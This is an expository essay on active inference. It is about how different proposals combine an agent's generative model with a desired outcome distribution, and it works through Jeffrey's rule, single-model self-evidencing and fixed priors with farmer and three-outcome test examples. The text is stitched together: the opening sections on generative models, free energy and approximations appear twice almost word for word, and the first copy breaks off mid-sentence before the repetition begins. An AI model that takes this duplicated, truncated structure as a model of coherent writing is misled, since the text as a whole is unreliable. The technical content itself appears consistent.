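# The reference function in active inference: how proposals for combining an agent's model with its desired outcomes differ, and what each makes the agent do

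## What a reference function is, and why Bayes' rule does not supply one for action

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it from the free energy principle, Friston's broader proposal that organisms stay within limits they can survive by minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and adjustable beliefs about whatever it has not observed, including its own next action. It both perceives and acts by adjusting these beliefs to fit a given function as closely as possible. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, call this function the reference.

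For perception alone, the model and the data determine the reference function. An agent that must also act needs a reference function that includes its goals, and researchers must choose how to combine those goals with the model. They have proposed several ways to do this, and agents built on different proposals choose differently in the same situation.

The free energy principle is meant to explain homeostasis, an organism's ability to keep variables such as blood sugar within a preferred range. An engineer would normally pick a target value and correct deviations from it. Active inference replaces the target value with a probability distribution over future outcomes, the desired distribution (p_des), which gives high probability to what the agent wants. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that a modeller generally has to specify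 this distribution in advance, and that researchers have given hardly any attention to how. The choice can strongly affect how reliably agents reach their target. In their 3×3 grid world, ten simulated agents with a separate, sharply peaked desired distribution for each time step all reached the target corner in every episode from the eighth on. Agents with one fixed distribution for the whole episode never became that reliable. Specifying p_des still leaves open how to use it.

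### The generative model

Gottwald and Braun use a farmer as their running example. The farmer cannot see the soil quality S, but can see the crop yield X that depends on it. The farmer can also fertilise (A), which together with the present soil quality affects the later soil quality S′, and through it the later yield X′. The generative model, p0, is the joint probability distribution over all five variables:

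p0(X, X′, S, S′, A) = p0(S) p0(X|S) p0(A) p0(S′|S, A) p0(X′|S′)

The name reflects that one can use such a distribution to generate simulated data. The soil qualities are hidden states, variables that the agent never observes directly and has to infer. The factor p0(A) is the probability of the agent's own action before any deliberation, something like a habit. Torresan and colleagues use the same structure over many time steps, with a plan (a fixed sequence of actions) in place of the single action and extra variables for the parameters that the agent has to learn.

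Inference in such a model is ordinary conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides into two steps, zeroing and rescaling. Suppose the farmer gives probability 0.6 to good soil and 0.4 to poor soil, and a large harvest has probability 0.8 on good soil and 0.3 on poor soil. When the harvest turns out large, the farmer first sets the probability of every possibility with a small harvest to zero. That leaves 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for good soil and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for poor soil. The farmer then rescales these by dividing each by their sum, 0.60, which gives 0.8 for good soil and 0.2 for poor soil.

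### Variational free energy

In a model with many variables, rescaling is the hard step because it requires dividing by a sum over every combination of the unknowns. Variational methods replace this division with a search.

The search needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p||r), which is the average, under p, of log(p/r). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so KL(p||r) and KL(r||p) generally differ, and the direction matters for questions about action.

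Now let φ be any non-negative function of the unknowns z, whether or not it sums to one. This is the reference function. Let q be a trial distribution, that is, a candidate set of beliefs about z. The variational free energy is the same average as before with φ in the second place:

F(q||φ) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / φ(z) )

Write C for the sum of φ over all z, and p_φ for φ/C, which is φ rescaled to sum to one. Since φ = C p_φ, the logarithm splits in two and

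F(q||φ) = KL(q||p_φ) − log C

Because the term −log C does not depend on q, the free energy is smallest exactly when the KL divergence is zero, that is, when q equals p_φ. The smallest value is −log C. In the farmer's case, φ is (0.48, 0.12). A trial distribution of (0.5, 0.5) has free energy 0.734. The distribution (0.8, 0.2), which is also the result of dividing φ by C, has the minimum free energy of 0.511, which is −log 0.60.

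Minimising free energy only rescales φ. Its practical advantage is that one can evaluate F without knowing C. One can also search within a restricted family of trial distributions when the full search takes too much computation. Machine-learning researchers call −F the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log C. Researchers also often write F as an "energy" (the average of −log φ under q) minus the entropy of q, which is the source of the thermodynamic name.

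Gottwald and Braun note that free energy is a measure of error between a distribution and a function, and that one could design many other measures with the same minimum. They compare it to the squared error between two numbers. If x minimises the squared distance to y, then x equals y, but this is uninformative unless we know y. Likewise, saying that an agent minimises free energy tells us almost nothing until we specify the reference function φ.

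For perception, the standard reference function is the generative model evaluated at the observed data, φ(z) = p0(x, z), where x is what the agent saw. Normalizing this function over z is Bayes' rule, and it requires no choices beyond the model.

### Mean-field and Bethe approximations

When the full search is too expensive, researchers restrict q. Two restrictions come up throughout the active inference literature.

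A mean-field approximation treats the hidden states as independent, so that q is a product of separate factors. Torresan and colleagues, following common practice, use one factor for the state at each time step given the plan. This makes the search easy because the factors can be updated in turn, but the approximation can be very poor when each state depends on the one before. Suppose an agent knows that it is either on the left or on the right, with equal probability, and that it will not move. The exact beliefs give probability one half to "left now, left later" and one half to "right now, right later". A product distribution that gives both sides some probability at both times must also give some to "left now, right later". The reference function gives that combination zero, so the free energy is infinite. The mean-field beliefs with the lowest free energy therefore put all their probability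 on one side, chosen arbitrarily. Gottwald and Braun found that agents with mean-field beliefs could fail to pursue their goals even in a simple grid world.

A Bethe approximation keeps more structure. It holds a joint belief over the variables that each factor of the model connects, so S and S′ can depend on each other, and it requires these beliefs to agree on any variable they share. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that an entropy correction stops shared variables from being counted twice, and that minimising the resulting free energy gives belief propagation, an older algorithm that passes messages between neighbouring parts of the model. Belief propagation is exact when the model's graph is a tree, meaning that it has no loops. The farmer's model, with the harvest already seen and the action fixed, is a tree.

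A bad approximation can keep an agent from reaching p_φ, but it does not change p_φ itself, which depends only on the reference function. When two active inference agents behave differently, either the approximation or the reference function may be responsible, and published comparisons do not always hold one of them fixed.

### A desired future is not an observation

The farmer has seen this year's harvest x and must decide whether to fertilise. We could try the same method as for perception. The unknowns are now S, S′, X′ and A, so we would set φ = p0(x, X′, S, S′, A), rescale it, and read off the probability of each action.

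To get the action probabilities, we sum over the other unknowns. The factor p0(X′|S′) sums to one over X′, and p0(S′|S, A) then sums to one over S′. After all the sums, p0(x) p0(A) remains, which rescales to p0(A), so the farmer's action probabilities are unchanged. In an appendix, Gottwald and Braun call such inference trivial. The result is correct because, in this model, the action has no effect on the earlier harvest, so the harvest is no evidence about the action.

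The calculation leaves out p_des, the desired distribution over the future yield X′. The generative model already gives X′ a predicted distribution, and Bayes' rule has no place for a second one. The rule takes a joint distribution and an observed value, and the future yield has not been observed.

If the farmer wanted only one particular yield x′, a fairly natural approach would be to suppose that X′ = x′ and compute p0(A|X′ = x′), since one can condition on a supposition as well as on evidence. Gottwald and Braun accept this as a straightforward use of Bayesian inference. It does not work when the farmer wants different yields to different degrees, because one can only condition on events, and a distribution that gives 1/2 to one yield and 1/3 to another is not an event.

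Statisticians and philosophers have met a similar difficulty in the theory of belief, when someone glimpses a thing in bad light and comes away with probabilities instead of a certainty. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Bart Jacobs, 2018) compares two well-known rules for updating on such evidence, one from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and one from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Jeffrey's rule treats the evidence as a probability distribution that the new beliefs must reproduce. Pearl's rule treats it as a set of weights by which to multiply the old beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of a disease is 12% by Jeffrey's rule and 3% by Pearl's. So even for plain belief, "update on this distribution" is an incomplete instruction until someone decides whether the distribution is a target for the new beliefs or a set of weights on the old ones.

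Gottwald and Braun make the same criticism of active inference. They argue, roughly, that variational inference starts from a given reference function and approximates its rescaled form, whereas in active inference one must first build the reference function by merging p0 and p_des. There is more than one way to merge them, and the choice is critical for what the agent does because it fixes the exact solution that free energy minimisation then approximates. No step of the variational method bears on this choice, so they conclude that the merge "lies outside the scope of variational Bayesian inference".

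One might answer that this is true of all Bayesian modelling. Bayes' rule did not supply the farmer's numbers for soil and harvests either. I don't think this reply — 

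## What a reference function is, and why Bayes' rule does not supply one for action

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it from the free energy principle, Friston's broader proposal that organisms stay within the conditions they can survive by minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and adjustable beliefs about whatever it has not observed, including its own next action. It both perceives and acts by adjusting these beliefs to fit a given function as closely as possible. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, call this function the reference.

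For perception alone, the model and the data determine the reference function. An agent that must also act needs a reference function that includes its goals, and researchers must choose how to combine those goals with the model. They have proposed several ways to do this, and agents built on different proposals choose differently in the same situation.

The free energy principle is meant to explain homeostasis, an organism's ability to keep variables such as blood sugar within a preferred range. An engineer would normally pick a target value and correct deviations from it. Active inference instead uses a probability distribution over future outcomes, the desired distribution (p_des), which gives high probability to what the agent wants. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that a modeller generally has to specify this distribution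 in advance, and that the literature has paid hardly any attention to how. The choice made a large difference in their 3×3 grid world. Ten simulated agents with a separate, sharply peaked desired distribution for each time step all reached the target corner in every episode from the eighth on. Agents with one fixed distribution for the whole episode never became that reliable. Specifying p_des still leaves open how the agent should use it.

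### The generative model

Gottwald and Braun use a farmer as their running example. The farmer cannot see the soil quality S, but can see the crop yield X that depends on it. The farmer can also fertilise (A), which together with the present soil quality affects the later soil quality S′, and through it the later yield X′. The generative model, p0, is the joint probability distribution over all five variables:

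p0(X, X′, S, S′, A) = p0(S) p0(X|S) p0(A) p0(S′|S, A) p0(X′|S′)

The name comes from being able to generate simulated data with such a distribution. The soil qualities are hidden states, which the agent never observes directly and has to infer. The factor p0(A) is the probability of the agent's own action before any deliberation, something like a habit. Torresan and colleagues extend the same structure over many time steps, replace the single action with a plan (a fixed sequence of actions), and add variables for the parameters that the agent has to learn.

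Inference in such a model is ordinary conditioning. Suppose the farmer gives probability 0.6 to good soil and 0.4 to poor soil, and a large harvest has probability 0.8 on good soil and 0.3 on poor soil. The harvest turns out large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditioning as two steps, zeroing and rescaling. In the first, the farmer discards every possibility in which the harvest was small, which leaves 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for good soil and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for poor soil. These add up to 0.60, so the farmer then divides each by 0.60, which gives 0.8 for good soil and 0.2 for poor soil.

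### Variational free energy

Rescaling is the hard step in a model with many variables, because the total to divide by is a sum over every combination of the unknowns. Variational methods replace this division with a search.

The search needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p||r) is the average, under p, of log(p/r). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. KL(p||r) and KL(r||p) generally differ, and the choice between them matters for questions about action.

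Now let φ be any non-negative function of the unknowns z, whether or not it sums to one. This is the reference function. Let q be a trial distribution, that is, a candidate set of beliefs about z. The variational free energy is the same average as before with φ in the second place:

F(q||φ) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / φ(z) )

Write C for the sum of φ over all z, and p_φ for φ/C, which is φ rescaled to sum to one. Since φ = C p_φ, the logarithm splits in two and

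F(q||φ) = KL(q||p_φ) − log C

The term −log C does not depend on q, so the free energy is smallest exactly when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when q equals p_φ. The minimum is then −log C. In the farmer's case, φ is (0.48, 0.12) and C is 0.60. A trial distribution of (0.5, 0.5) has free energy 0.734. The distribution (0.8, 0.2), which is also the result of dividing φ by C, has the minimum free energy of −log 0.60, or 0.511.

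Minimising free energy only rescales φ. It is useful in practice because one can evaluate F without knowing C, and can search within a restricted family of trial distributions when the full search would take too much computation. Machine-learning researchers call −F the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log C. F is also commonly written as an "energy" (the average of −log φ under q) minus the entropy of q, which is the source of its thermodynamic name.

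Gottwald and Braun point out that free energy is only one of many possible error measures between a distribution and a function φ that share the same minimum. They compare it to the squared error between two numbers. If x minimises the squared distance to y, then x equals y, but this is uninformative unless we know y. Likewise, "this agent minimises free energy" has hardly any content until somebody specifies φ.

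For perception, the standard reference function is the generative model evaluated at the observed data, φ(z) = p0(x, z), where x is what the agent saw. Rescaling this function into a probability distribution over z is Bayes' rule, and it requires no choice beyond the model.

### Mean-field and Bethe approximations

When the full search is too expensive, researchers restrict q. Two restrictions come up throughout the active inference literature.

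A mean-field approximation treats the hidden states as independent of one another, so q is a product of separate factors. Torresan and colleagues, following common practice, use one factor for the state at each time step given the plan. This makes the search easy, because the factors can be updated in turn, but it can go badly wrong when each state depends on the one before. For example, suppose an agent knows that it is on the left or the right, with even odds, and that it will not move. The exact beliefs are half "left now, left later" and half "right now, right later". A product distribution that gives both sides some probability at each time step must also give some to "left now, right later". The reference function gives that combination zero probability, so the free energy is infinite. The best mean-field beliefs therefore put all the probability on one side, chosen arbitrarily. Gottwald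 and Braun found that agents with mean-field beliefs could fail to pursue their goals even in a simple grid world.

A Bethe approximation keeps more structure. It holds a joint belief over the variables that each factor of the model connects, so S and S′ can depend on each other, and it requires these beliefs to agree on any variable they share. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) explains that an entropy correction stops shared variables from counting twice, and that minimising the resulting free energy gives belief propagation, an older algorithm that passes messages between neighbouring parts of the model. Belief propagation is exact when the model's graph is a tree, meaning that it has no loops, as is the case for the farmer's model.

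A bad approximation can make an agent miss p_φ. It has no effect on what p_φ is, which depends on the reference function alone.

### A desired future is not an observation

The farmer has seen this year's harvest x and must decide whether to fertilise. We could try the same recipe as for perception. The unknowns are now S, S′, X′ and A, so we would set φ = p0(x, X′, S, S′, A), rescale it, and read off the probability of each action.

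To get the action probabilities, we sum out the other unknowns. The factor p0(X′|S′) sums to one over X′, and then p0(S′|S, A) sums to one over S′. This leaves p0(x) p0(A), which rescales to p0(A), so the farmer's action probabilities are the same as at the start. In an appendix, Gottwald and Braun call such inference trivial. Bayes' rule correctly leaves the probabilities unchanged, because in this model the action has no effect on the earlier harvest, so the harvest is no evidence about the action.

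The calculation leaves out p_des, the desired distribution over the future yield X′. The generative model already gives X′ a distribution, so there are now two distributions over one variable, one predicted and one desired. Bayes' rule has no place for the desired one, because it takes a joint distribution and an observed value, and nobody has observed the future yield.

If the farmer wanted one particular yield x′ and cared about nothing else, the farmer could suppose that X′ = x′ and compute p0(A|X′ = x′), since one can condition on a supposition as well as on evidence. Gottwald and Braun accept this as a straightforward use of Bayesian inference. It doesn't work when the farmer wants different yields to different degrees, because ordinary conditioning needs an event, not a distribution that gives 1/2 to one yield and 1/3 to another.

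Statisticians and philosophers have met a similar difficulty in the theory of belief when evidence is uncertain, as when someone glimpses an object in bad light and can only assign probabilities to what it is. Bart Jacobs's *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) compares two well-known rules for this case, one from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and one from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Jeffrey's rule treats the evidence as a probability distribution, which the new beliefs adopt for the variable in question. Pearl's rule treats it as a set of weights by which to multiply the old beliefs. In one of Jacobs's examples, the probability of a disease is 12% by Jeffrey's rule and 3% by Pearl's. So even for plain belief, the instruction "update on this distribution" is incomplete unless it specifies whether to adopt the distribution or use it as weights.

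Gottwald and Braun also object that active inference has to build its reference function, whereas variational inference starts from a given one and approximates its rescaled form. Building it means merging p0 and p_des, which can be done in more than one way. The choice of merge is critical to what the agent does because it fixes the exact solution that free energy minimisation then approximates. No step of the variational method helps to choose the merge, so they conclude that the problem "lies outside the scope of variational Bayesian inference".

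All Bayesian modelling needs inputs that Bayes' rule does not supply, such as the farmer's numbers for soil and harvests. In perception, however, p0 and x together determine φ, whereas in action one can fix p0, x and p_des and still not know φ. Comparing the minimum free energies of rival reference functions does not help, because multiplying φ by ten lowers the minimum by log 10 and leaves the beliefs unchanged.

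Gottwald and Braun sorted the proposals published up to 2020 into two groups. Some modify the prior over actions with a specially designed value function, and others multiply p_des directly into the model. Some proponents of active inference hold that there is nothing to merge, because a single model serves for both prediction and preference. More recent work still leaves a choice to the modeller. Nuijten and colleagues multiply preferences into the predictive model, but list the objective as something the modeller has to select separately from the model.

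### The test problem

Gottwald and Braun's appendix contains a decision problem small enough to solve exactly, so any difference between two agents must come from how they combine p0 and p_des. The problem has three possible outcomes and two actions, each with prior probability 1/2.

| Outcome | Desired probability | Probability under action 1 | Probability under action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
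| 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Action 1 guarantees the second-best outcome, while action 2 gives the best or the worst with equal probability. Neither is obviously right, and no mixture of the two reproduces p_des, because any mixture makes outcomes 2 and 3 equally likely and p_des does not.

Three hidden states produce the outcomes. Action 1 leads to state 1, and action 2 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. State 1 always produces outcome 1. State 2 produces outcome 2 with probability t and outcome 3 with probability 1 − t, and state 3 does the reverse. The parameter t therefore sets how reliably an observation reveals the state. At t = 1 the outcome has the same number as the state, and at t = 0 outcomes 2 and 3 are swapped, so the outcome identifies the state perfectly in both cases. At t = 1/2 states 2 and 3 each produce outcomes 2 and 3 with equal probability,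 so knowing which of the two states holds still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome (log 2, or 0.693, in natural units).

None of this changes the table. Action 2 yields outcomes 2 and 3 with probability 1/2 each, whatever the value of t. An agent that cares only about outcomes has no reason to consider t, but some agents may do so anyway.

Conditioning on the past gives (1/2, 1/2) here, as it must.

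### Jeffrey's rule as a first attempt

The most direct way to bring in p_des is to treat it as uncertain evidence and apply Jeffrey's rule. In its home setting the rule works as follows. Someone has a probability distribution P, and an experience gives them new probabilities R for a set of mutually exclusive possibilities γ1, …, γn. The new probability of any proposition α is

J(α) = Σ P(α|γi) R(γi)

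The rule gives the γi their new probabilities and leaves all probabilities conditional on a particular γi unchanged. As *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) notes, J is the closest distribution to P in KL divergence among those that give the γi their new probabilities.

For action, the possibilities are the future outcomes and p_des takes the place of R:

p(A|p_des) = Σ p0(A|x′) p_des(x′)

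Gottwald and Braun describe how an agent could carry this out. It draws a goal x′ at random from p_des, then infers the action assuming x′ occurs. In the test problem, only action 1 produces outcome 1, and only action 2 produces outcomes 2 and 3, so the goal determines the action. Action 1 therefore has probability 1/3 and action 2 has probability 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, whatever the value of t.

This does amount to a reference function, namely

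φ(x′, a) = p0(x′, a) × p_des(x′) / p0(x′)

It already sums to one, so minimising free energy hands it back unchanged. Nothing in the variational formalism counts against it.

The rule makes the agent match its desired distribution, meaning it seeks outcomes distributed according to p_des. An agent that maximised would instead seek outcomes to which p_des gives high probability. In *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021), Jacobs proved that an update by Jeffrey's rule never increases the KL divergence from the target distribution to the predicted one. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025) give a shorter proof in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*. In the test problem, for example, the predicted outcomes under the uniform action prior are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and KL(p_des||predicted) is 0.144. With action probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the predicted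 outcomes become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the divergence falls to 0.087, the lowest value that any pair of action probabilities gives.

A uniform prediction is strange for an agent that wants outcome 3 three times as much as outcome 2. The rule would give the same result if the agent had no preference. If p_des were (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), action 2 would still get probability 2/3, because two of the three goals the agent might draw lead to it. How the 2/3 of desired probability on outcomes 2 and 3 is divided between them has no effect.

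A more serious fault appears when a goal is almost out of reach. Suppose p_des is unchanged and action 1 still guarantees outcome 1, but action 2 now produces outcome 3 only once in a million tries and outcome 2, the least wanted, the rest of the time. Surely the agent should now lean towards action 1, but Jeffrey's rule still gives action 2 a probability of 2/3. This happens because the reference function divides by p0(x′), so an outcome that is a million times less likely under the model gets a million times the weight, and the two factors cancel. In the sampling procedure, the agent draws outcome 3 as its goal half the time, then correctly infers that only action 2 could bring it about.

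The rule partly accounts for what the agent can achieve, because the inference step favours actions that are more likely to lead to the chosen goal. But Gottwald and Braun object that the goal itself is chosen only for its desirability. They point to methods that condition on an invented "success" event instead. In their grid-world simulations, these methods could settle on goals that were both achievable and desired.

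The theorem proved by Jacobs and by Pinzón and Palamidessi does not prevent a bad result here. The divergence falls by the same 0.057 in the one-in-a-million version as in the original problem, since the rule changes the action probabilities in the same way. But the average of p_des over the predicted outcomes drops from about 0.25 to about 0.22, so by the maximising standard the agent has made its prospects worse. Jacobs had shown that this can happen under Jeffrey's rule, whereas Pearl's rule raises the average of a set of weights.

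The rule is also discontinuous where an outcome's probability reaches zero. Pinzón and Palamidessi's version requires the model to give positive probability to every outcome that has positive probability in the target distribution. If outcome 3 becomes impossible, p0(A|x′) is zero divided by zero for that outcome, and the rule is undefined. A natural repair is to drop outcome 3 and rescale the rest of p_des, which puts 2/3 on outcome 1 and 1/3 on outcome 2. Action 1 then gets probability 2/3. With this repair, lowering the chance of outcome 3 from one in a million to zero reverses the preference between the two actions, though no agent could easily detect the change.

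## Using one model for both prediction and preference

Jeffrey's rule starts from two distributions, one predicted and one desired. Some proponents of active inference hold that an organism's preferences are what its own model leads it to expect of itself, so there is no separate p_des to merge with the predicted distribution.

Homeostasis makes it plausible that one distribution can serve as both forecast and goal. A healthy animal's blood sugar stays within a narrow range nearly all the time, so an accurate model of the animal's life gives high probability to the levels that keep it alive. If its blood sugar falls below that range, the animal is in a state that is improbable under its model, and it can return to a probable one by eating. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) makes the general point that a system's high-probability states are by definition the ones that attract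 it, so we can interpret their probability as their value.

### Action as fulfilling a prediction

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) applied an early agent built on this idea to the mountain-car problem, a standard test in control theory. A weak car has to park on a slope that it cannot climb directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The agent solved the problem by minimising free energy, with no reward or utility in its design.

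Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, stated the principle in general form by defining the value of an observation as the logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives it, also called the log evidence. Free energy is never lower than minus this value, so an agent can pursue valuable observations by keeping its free energy low. It can lower its free energy through perception, by revising its beliefs to fit its observations, or by acting to bring about observations that fit its beliefs.

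Cost functions then become prior beliefs. In the simpler of the paper's two schemes, the agent has a prior about how hidden states change, and the modellers set this prior to the transitions that an optimal controller would produce. The agent therefore expects to behave optimally, and it picks the action most likely to bring about the observations it expects. This reproduces optimal behaviour, but someone must already have solved the control problem to write down the prior. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that active inference "does not solve the optimal control problem explicitly".

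Their second scheme requires less of the modeller. The agent also infers its own future actions, and the goal is a prior over the final state. In a mountain-car simulation with 1,024 discrete states, the agent initially believed that in 16 steps it would be stationary at the parking place. It inferred a route consistent with that belief, which first led away from the target, and followed that route fairly closely.

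Friston and colleagues give two reasons to use priors even where a cost function gives the same behaviour. First, they object that value explains little when it is defined as whatever optimal behaviour maximises, whereas one can at least ask where a prior came from. They suggest that priors come from learning within a lifetime and natural selection over longer periods. Second, they argue that priors can express more. A prior over trajectories can specify the rotational movements involved in walking and handwriting, which no value function over states can.

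Replacing costs with priors has been connected to the complete class theorem, a result in statistics. The theorem says that any admissible decision rule (roughly, one for which no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some) is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function. The pair need not be unique, so one can move content from the cost function into the prior without changing what the agent does. But then we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which parts of the prior are predictions and which are preferences.

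### Self-evidencing and constrained entropy

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls this behaviour self-evidencing, meaning that an agent acts to gather evidence for its own model. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (Fisher and Hohwy, 2024) compares it to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone who "prophesies" that they are drinking coffee when they have none has a prediction error, and they look around until they have a hot cup in their hand, which removes the error.

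Kiefer (2025) gives the most explicit recent defence of the one-model position in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. Intrinsic motivation comes from an agent's own make-up and needs no external reward. Kiefer compares active inference with two other formal accounts of it. An empowered agent seeks situations in which its actions most influence what it will later observe. A maximum-occupancy agent seeks the most varied future of actions and states. Kiefer argues that all three kinds of agent maximise entropy under some constraint, and that in active inference the model supplies the constraint. Free energy is energy minus entropy, so minimising it keeps beliefs as spread out as possible while penalising whatever the model makes improbable.

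Maximum occupancy seems to be a counterexample because it has no explicit constraint. Kiefer replies that these agents avoid death in simulations only because the programmers represent death as a state with no further variety. Real death dissolves the boundary between body and surroundings, which raises entropy, so an agent that sought only entropy should seek it. To stay alive, an agent must already distinguish itself from its environment and act to preserve that distinction. If this is right, being an agent entails preferring to continue to exist. The argument does not account for more specific preferences, such as the farmer's preference for one crop yield over another.

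Kiefer grants that many simulations use a separate distribution for specific preferences, but says that this is "not a deep feature of active inference". For the alternative, he cites *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). On Kiefer's reading, the preference model is the predictive model averaged over actions, with each action weighted by its prior probability. An action scores well if its predicted consequences are close to this average.

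### The test problem with a single model

In the test problem the average outcomes are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Action 1 leads to (1, 0, 0), and its KL divergence from the average is log(1 ÷ 1/2) = log 2. Action 2 leads to (0, 1/2, 1/2), and its divergence is ½ log 2 + ½ log 2, which is also log 2, so the agent is indifferent between the two actions.

This calculation doesn't use the desired distribution, so an agent that wanted outcome 3 a thousand times as much as either of the others would be just as indifferent.

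Nor does the tie depend on the particular numbers. Da Costa and colleagues derive their score, a form of expected free energy, as an identity: it equals minus the logarithm of the action's own probability. If we raise the prior probability of action 1 to 0.9, the scores become 0.105 and 2.303, and converting them back into probabilities gives 0.9 and 0.1 again. The agent does whatever it was already disposed to do. (The derivation assumes that the state of the world fixes exactly what the agent observes and does, which is true of the test problem only at t = 0 and t = 1. At other values the full score also penalises action 2 for uncertain observations, but p_des is still absent.)

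This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the score to make a new choice, though not for the derivation, which describes agents whose behaviour already has a probability distribution. When Da Costa and colleagues simulate a choice, they set the preferences by hand instead of averaging over actions. Their agent stands in a T-shaped maze in which one upper arm pays $1,000, the other costs $1,000, and the bottom arm holds a cue that reveals which is which. The preferences they set match these payoffs. Averaging over uniformly chosen actions would have made the reward and the punishment equally likely, and so equally "preferred". In an appendix, they also allow the modeller to specify the preference model independently, provided that it agrees with the predictive model on anything they share, such as how states produce observations.

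We could instead build the desired outcomes into the one model by making its outcome distribution, averaged over actions, equal p_des. No mixture of the two actions gives p_des, so we have to change the model's predictions as well. If action 1 still leads only to outcome 1 and action 2 never leads to it, exactly one model works. It gives the actions probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and it predicts that action 2 will produce outcome 3 with probability 3/4. The true probability is 1/2, so the agent now has a false belief about action 2. This model is the same joint distribution as the reference function from Jeffrey's rule.

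### The objection from wishful belief

The false belief causes two problems. First, the agent predicts badly. Each time it takes action 2, the outcome surprises it by 0.144 more on average than it would surprise an agent with the correct probabilities. Second, and worse, if the agent can learn, it will find that action 2 produces outcome 3 only half the time and will correct the 3/4 to 1/2. Its average outcomes then become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and it no longer "prefers" outcome 3 to outcome 2. It has removed the mismatch between model and world by losing its preference, and nothing in the definition of free energy makes getting the coffee better than ceasing to expect it.

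Fisher and Hohwy accept that belief under the free energy principle is wishful in a neutral sense, since an agent could equally "wish" for gloom. They also accept that such an agent is not directly concerned with truth, and that its beliefs could in principle be coherent and all false. They answer that reality constrains the wishing. If there is no coffee in the house, the prediction error persists, and it would be a miracle if an agent consistently obtained coffee by acting on wholly false beliefs about cupboards and cups. They still expect many biases to survive, especially optimism, which can benefit an animal by making it try things, but only where enough good outcomes are available. In one line of research they cite, optimism helped people maintain their immune response under stress, but when the stress lasted more than a week, optimists had a weaker response than pessimists.

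This answers the worry that self-evidencing agents would lose touch with the world. It is a weaker answer to the worry about preferences, because when an agent stores a preference as a prediction, the observations that correct its false predictions also gradually weaken that preference.

A better defence is that some beliefs do not change with evidence. Fisher and Hohwy mention a fish that "believes" it belongs in water. Evolution tests this belief over many generations, but no single fish revises it. The 2012 schemes also have beliefs of this kind. In the simpler one, Friston and colleagues put all the prior probability for the transition parameters on a single value, so no observation can change it. The standard reply to the "dark room" objection depends on such beliefs too. The objection is that an agent that minimises surprise should sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.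 *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) replies that surprise is relative to a model, and that most creatures have priors, innate or learned, under which a dark room is very surprising. That seems right, but a prisoner who has spent years in the dark should by now predict darkness. If the prisoner still wants to get out, at least one of these priors has not changed with the evidence.

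The defence therefore divides the model's beliefs into those that track the world and those that stay fixed while the agent changes the world to fit them. The fixed beliefs serve the same function as p_des. A modeller building an agent also has to decide which beliefs to fix, and cannot leave that to evolution.

*Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) describes what this involves in a neural-network agent that Kai Ueltzhöffer built for the mountain-car problem in 2018. Ueltzhöffer reserved one dimension of the agent's hidden state for the goal. He fixed the model's prediction for that dimension at the target position, and the corresponding part of the agent's inferred state at the car's observed position. Champion and colleagues accept fixing the prediction, since that only defines the generative model, but they expect fixing the inferred state to push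 the agent's beliefs further from the correct posterior. They also point out that the modeller must redo this work for every new task, and that it is unclear how to encode "eat the dots and avoid the ghosts" in the hidden state of an agent that plays Pac-Man.

The 2012 schemes avoid part of the problem by keeping accurate knowledge of action outside the generative model, in a separate mapping from actions to their immediate sensory consequences, which the agent uses to choose. Suppose such an agent has p_des as its fixed expectations and the true outcome probabilities as its mapping. Its average surprise is log 3, or 1.099, for action 1 and ½ log 6 + ½ log 2, or 1.242, for action 2, so it takes action 1. This agent can learn about the world without losing its preferences, but it has two distributions over the same outcomes and a rule for combining them.

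### Target distribution or generative model

Champion and colleagues raise a related objection to the notation. The usual definition of expected free energy contains a joint distribution over observations and hidden states, P(o, s), which the literature calls the generative model. They argue that P(o, s) is better understood as a target distribution that encodes the agent's preferences. In the standard generative model, each hidden state depends on the previous state and action, but P(o, s) has no such dependence. If P(o, s) is a target, expected free energy may not be the expectation of variational free energy, and one can no longer claim that an agent minimises variational free energy by minimising expected free energy.

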